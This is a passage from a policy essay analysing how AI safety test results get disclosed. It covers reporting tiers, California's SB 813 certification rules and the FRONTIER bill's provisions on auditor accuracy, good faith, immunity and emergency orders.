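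| A test revealed an unexpected dangerous ability or failed safeguard, or independent tests agree | A short notice within 7 days and a full report later | The same |
| Someone has confirmed a serious flaw in a released model | A notice within 72 hours | A warning with precautions at the same time, if the flaw affects them |
| Facts suggest that serious harm is imminent | A notice within 24 hours, whether or not anyone has confirmed them | An immediate warning if they can reduce the harm |

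The pathogen result would belong in the second row. Officials would hear about it within a week, and the developer could take longer to consult a virologist. The hospital would hear nothing because the flaw doesn't affect its letters. The payslip result would reach the bank quickly, directly or through the software firm.

Tiers bring back some of the discretion that separation is supposed to remove, because the developer decides which tier a result belongs in. A company could call an alarming result routine to avoid the seven-day deadline. The quarterly list makes this risky, since the result would still appear there and an official could ask why no notice had arrived. Without the list, tiers would have much the same weakness as *Brady*'s materiality test.

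### Certification as a legal defence in California

The legislative digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that California's legislators considered giving developers of certified models an advantage in court, then settled for much less. An early version would have made certification an affirmative defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage, so a developer could defeat a claim by proving that its model was certified when the harm occurred. A later version replaced this with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care, so a claimant could still have won by proving otherwise.

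The presumption might have changed less than its critics feared, because a claimant in an ordinary negligence case already has to prove that the defendant was careless. But it could have influenced juries and settlements, particularly when the claimant couldn't see the developer's tests. It also depended on the certificate the model held at the time of the injury. Suppose a developer found a dangerous weakness in May and told nobody, and the model injured someone in June. The auditor would have had no reason to withdraw the certificate, so the certificate could still have helped the developer in court.

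A legislator who wanted to revive the presumption could encourage disclosure by denying it to any developer that had withheld an adverse result from its auditor. Even so, the certificate should count only for the risks and the model version that the auditor examined. An audit of a model's hacking ability provides little evidence of whether the developer took care to reduce the risks from pathogens.

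By January 2026, the version described in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) still provided for certification but no longer listed a presumption. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, argued that IVOs could turn adaptable guardrails into "enforceable, certifiable standards" and compared IVOs to the private bodies that set accounting standards. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that the bill lacked "clear incentives and sufficient guardrails". Its point about incentives seems fair, since a voluntary audit costs money and could reveal something embarrassing. Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members bring lawsuits for injured people, also opposed the bill.

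SB 813 became law in September 2026. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that someone has performed an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This resembles the usual American approach to product safety rules, which lets a jury consider a company's compliance but still find its product defective. Failure to meet an SB 813 standard also cannot create liability by itself. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the law as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January, although the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to develop the criteria for IVOs.

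The enacted text avoids making a certificate decisive, but it doesn't give anyone a right to adverse results. IVOs must report each year on their methods and on changes to their governance and funding, but they don't have to report what they found. A developer with two bad audits and one good one could show customers only the good one, as in the example where 33% looks like 5%. A claimant might obtain the other two through a court, but a hospital choosing a model would have no such power.

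The audits may also provide little information about the model itself. Legislators removed wording about whether an AI system meets minimum safety requirements, and the law now covers audits of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. A developer could therefore show a jury an audit that involved no testing of the model. The jury should also be told that the model wasn't tested, and the claimant's lawyer would have good reason to tell them.

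### Certification, good faith and immunity in the FRONTIER bill

The FRONTIER bill, H.R. 9925, doesn't offer developers a presumption of reasonable care for passing an IVO's assessment, but several of its other clauses could affect what people are willing to report. The clauses discussed here come from the U.S. House of Representatives text of July and may change. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that the bill's sponsors were rewriting it and had not released the full text.

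The lead assessor would have to certify that an IVO's report is accurate and omits nothing material, but it is unclear what "accurate" means for an uncertain result. A report could accurately describe the pathogen result and state that nobody knows whether the help would work. But an assessor who thought the certificate guaranteed that the model was dangerous might find it safest to leave the finding out until a virologist confirmed it. The ban on omissions discourages this, but the assessor might argue that an unconfirmed result isn't material. Congress could prevent this by having the assessor certify that the report accurately describes the tests, their results and the remaining doubts. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol could have met that standard even though METR distrusted its own main estimate.

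The licensing rules give IVOs a better incentive. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill and praised the idea of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the failure resulted from the developer's refusal to act. It would therefore have good reason to report a weakness it wasn't sure about. It might report too many weaknesses, as the banks in Takáts's model do, so it should have to rank its findings by seriousness and confidence.

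The good-faith exception for developers seems roughly right. The bill would forbid a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement or conveying a false impression in the transparency report it publishes with a new model. The ban would not apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If the developer disclosed the 6 successes and added that it doubted the answers would work, it wouldn't break this rule merely because a virologist later disagreed.

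The exception doesn't cover the separate duty to publish the results of catastrophic risk assessments. A developer could be honestly wrong about what a result means, but it couldn't omit the result because it had honest doubts about it. A broader reporting law could copy this arrangement. Its main gap, as in the state laws, would be that a developer could avoid the duty by calling a test exploratory.

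IVOs would get much stronger protection than developers, because victims of a catastrophe could sue them only for wilful misconduct. Under the bill's definition, which comes from a law on emergency medical products, the IVO must have acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and despite an obvious and very serious risk. An IVO that had followed the bill and the regulations could not, as a matter of law, have committed wilful misconduct. Victims also couldn't demand documents until the IVO had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

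Some immunity is reasonable because few organizations could afford insurance against a claim for thousands of deaths, and a shortage of IVOs would leave the government with fewer reports. But the immunity covers only losses connected with a catastrophic risk that has materialized. If an IVO wrongly approved a model that later killed people, it would usually be immune from the victims' claims. If it wrongly warned that a model was dangerous and the developer lost $80 million by delaying a release, the immunity would not apply because no catastrophe had occurred. The developer could sue, although the IVO's contract or general legal protections for reports to officials might defeat the claim.

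This is backward for a law meant to bring dangers to light early. Congress should protect an IVO that honestly warns officials and clearly states its doubts, even if the warning proves wrong. It could reduce protection for an IVO that approved a model after ignoring an adverse result in its own files.

The bill's rules on emergency orders come closest to the separation argument, because they require more evidence for longer restrictions. After a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order restricting it for up to 45 days, without needing a technical assessment first. A final order would require a written finding with its factual basis, and a technical assessment if the Secretary had published methods for making one. It would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with a new finding based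 on current facts.

Officials could use the pathogen result to decide whether to investigate. If they found signs of an imminent catastrophe, they could restrict the model while a virologist checked the answers. They would need better evidence than 6 unchecked successes to keep the restriction in place.

Most weaknesses won't threaten imminent catastrophe, and the July text gives officials few options for handling such weaknesses between asking for another assessment and doing nothing. Fathom asked for tools that would let the government push companies to close gaps earlier. Trahan's outline of 19 November includes a power to order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). If Congress adopts this power, the bill should state what evidence an order requires. An order to add a filter within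 a month could reasonably rest on weaker evidence than an order to withdraw the model, but neither standard should determine whether the developer has to report the result.
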